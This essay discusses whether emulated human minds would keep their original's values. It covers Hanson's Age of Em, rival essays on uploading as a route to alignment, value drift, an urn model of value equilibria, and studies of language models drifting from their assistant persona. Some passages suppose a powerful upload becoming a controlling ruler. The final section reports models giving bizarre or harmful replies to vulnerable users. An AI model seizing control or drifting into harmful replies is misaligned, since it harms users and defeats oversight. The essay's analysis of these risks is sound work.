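In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulated people and expects their values to follow their circumstances. As Oesterheld reports, Hanson thinks that cheap copying would push their incomes down to near subsistence, and that poorer societies tend to value self-sacrifice, hard work, religion and obedience to authority. Emulated people would therefore tend to share those values. They would also identify strongly with their jobs, since most would have been made to do them. Competition would favour those who did not mind making short-lived copies, so they might come to care more about the survival of their group of copies than about any one member.

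Circumstances determine values only loosely. Hanson says that people with the values of poor farming societies are less bothered by violence towards animals. Oesterheld also lists a pressure towards caring more about animals, since emulated people would not need to eat them or test drugs on them and so would have no reason to suppress their concern. He writes that such arguments should move our estimates by a few percentage points at most.

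People in rich and poor societies differ in how they grew up as well as in their current wealth. The first emulated people would have grown up as humans, many of them in comfort. Leijen and colleagues found no change over 12 years in the values of the oldest generation they studied, so a copy of a sixty-year-old might become poor without adopting the values common in poor countries. In a related objection, a critic on Econlib (2016) argues that Hanson often predicts how copies will behave from how people usually behave in the same situation. Yet Hanson expects companies to copy only a tiny, unusual group of people, who may not behave as most people do.

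Writers who hope that emulations will make advanced AI safe rely more on the character of the person emulated. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* claims that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and would protect them even if it became the most powerful agent in the world. It also makes the stronger claim that some people's emulations, though not everybody's, could serve their originals' wishes almost perfectly. The essay supports the first claim with little beyond its writer's confidence and the lack of a good objection.

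He suspects that in most cases near-perfect agreement would eventually decay into the weaker kind, or worse. A copy made once would tend to drift from its original, he writes, and would have to keep studying that person just to understand what they wanted. He also accepts that a copy might go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than everything else, living through about 27 years in a day.

*3. Uploading* takes the opposite position, that human uploads are not aligned with humanity or with each other, because human beings aren't. It defines a well-aligned agent as one that has no interests of its own and wants only what is best for the people it serves. Most humans have a conscience, but even good parents don't meet that standard. As evidence, the essay cites the invention of locks and the record of autocrats, though it admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. It argues that even a very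 moral person with superhuman abilities might become a controlling ruler, and it considers uploading more dangerous than AI.

These two essays disagree less than they seem to. One considers whether a copy would be loyal to the person it came from, and does not accept that "human values" in general exist. The other considers whether the copy would be good for everyone. Stalin's emulation, for example, might have been devoted to Stalin and still been bad for everyone else. The second question matters more if we hope that a trusted person's copy would look after the rest of us. The evidence on obedience and on guards supports caution about that, but it supports less than the second essay claims, because the people in those studies had limited power and hardly any of them sought it.

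Bostrom's position lies between the two. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks a possible benefit of emulations is that they would inherit human values, but adds that humans are often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation whose page on emulation adapts his arguments, writes that an emulation seems more likely than other AI to have human motives, but that it isn't clear the motives would last in an alien digital environment. The loss of the person's surroundings is another reason for this doubt, though the evidence from migrants gives some reason to think the motives would partly recover.

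Another dispute, in the forum discussion that followed *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, was over whether drift is bad at all. One commenter argued that a much faster copy would soon have different values. The essay's writer replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed, and that he felt protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years earlier. The commenter answered that people approve of their present values because they judge by those values, and that the better test is whether the earlier self would have approved.

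People would find that test hard to apply in advance. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported on surveys of more than 19,000 people, in which people of every age thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years and expected to change little in the next ten. Someone who sincerely promises that their copy will never turn against them is making the same kind of forecast.

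The essay's writer also guessed that one person's values may not always settle into a unique equilibrium, and that where they settle depends on the environment. An equilibrium here is the set of values a person would end up with after enough living and thinking. A simple model shows how a person could reach one of several possible equilibria. An urn starts with a red ball for loyalty and a blue ball for fairness. Each time the two values conflict, a ball is drawn at random and the person acts on the value it represents. The ball then goes back with another of the same colour, since acting on a value may strengthen it.

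The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any level from 0 to 100%. Two copies of one person would each end up with firm values, typically about 41 percentage points apart. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, as it might for someone who has already faced many such conflicts, the typical difference is about 15 points.

Real people probably don't change the way an urn does. Nothing pulls an urn back to where it began, but some of the Ingrian migrants' values moved back, and people's traits still correlate with their earlier ones after decades. These findings favour a set point of some kind. However, the migrants' values did not return all the way, and a set point may itself depend on a body and a culture that an emulated person would not have.

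### Characters that a language model plays

Language models are AI systems that predict text, and they can write in the voice of almost any character. Developers train them to play a helpful assistant by default, and researchers have begun to measure how consistently they do so. Tommaso Tosato and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to more than 25 models and collected over 500,000 answers. Just changing the order of the questions shifted scores by up to 20%, and giving a model a detailed character to play could make its answers more variable. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far each is playing the assistant. Models tended to drift from that role in emotional conversations with vulnerable users and when asked about their own workings, and this sometimes led to bizarre or harmful replies.

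This is weak evidence that an emulated person would have several selves. A model learned its characters from the writing of millions of people, so two of them may have nothing in common. A brain's states all grew out of one life and mostly share one set of memories, and people's scores hardly depend on the order of the questions. Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) also used training to cut inconsistency by more than half in models playing patients, students and conversation partners. Questions about their own nature were among those that destabilized the models, and this may still matter for an emulated person, who could hardly avoid asking what they were.
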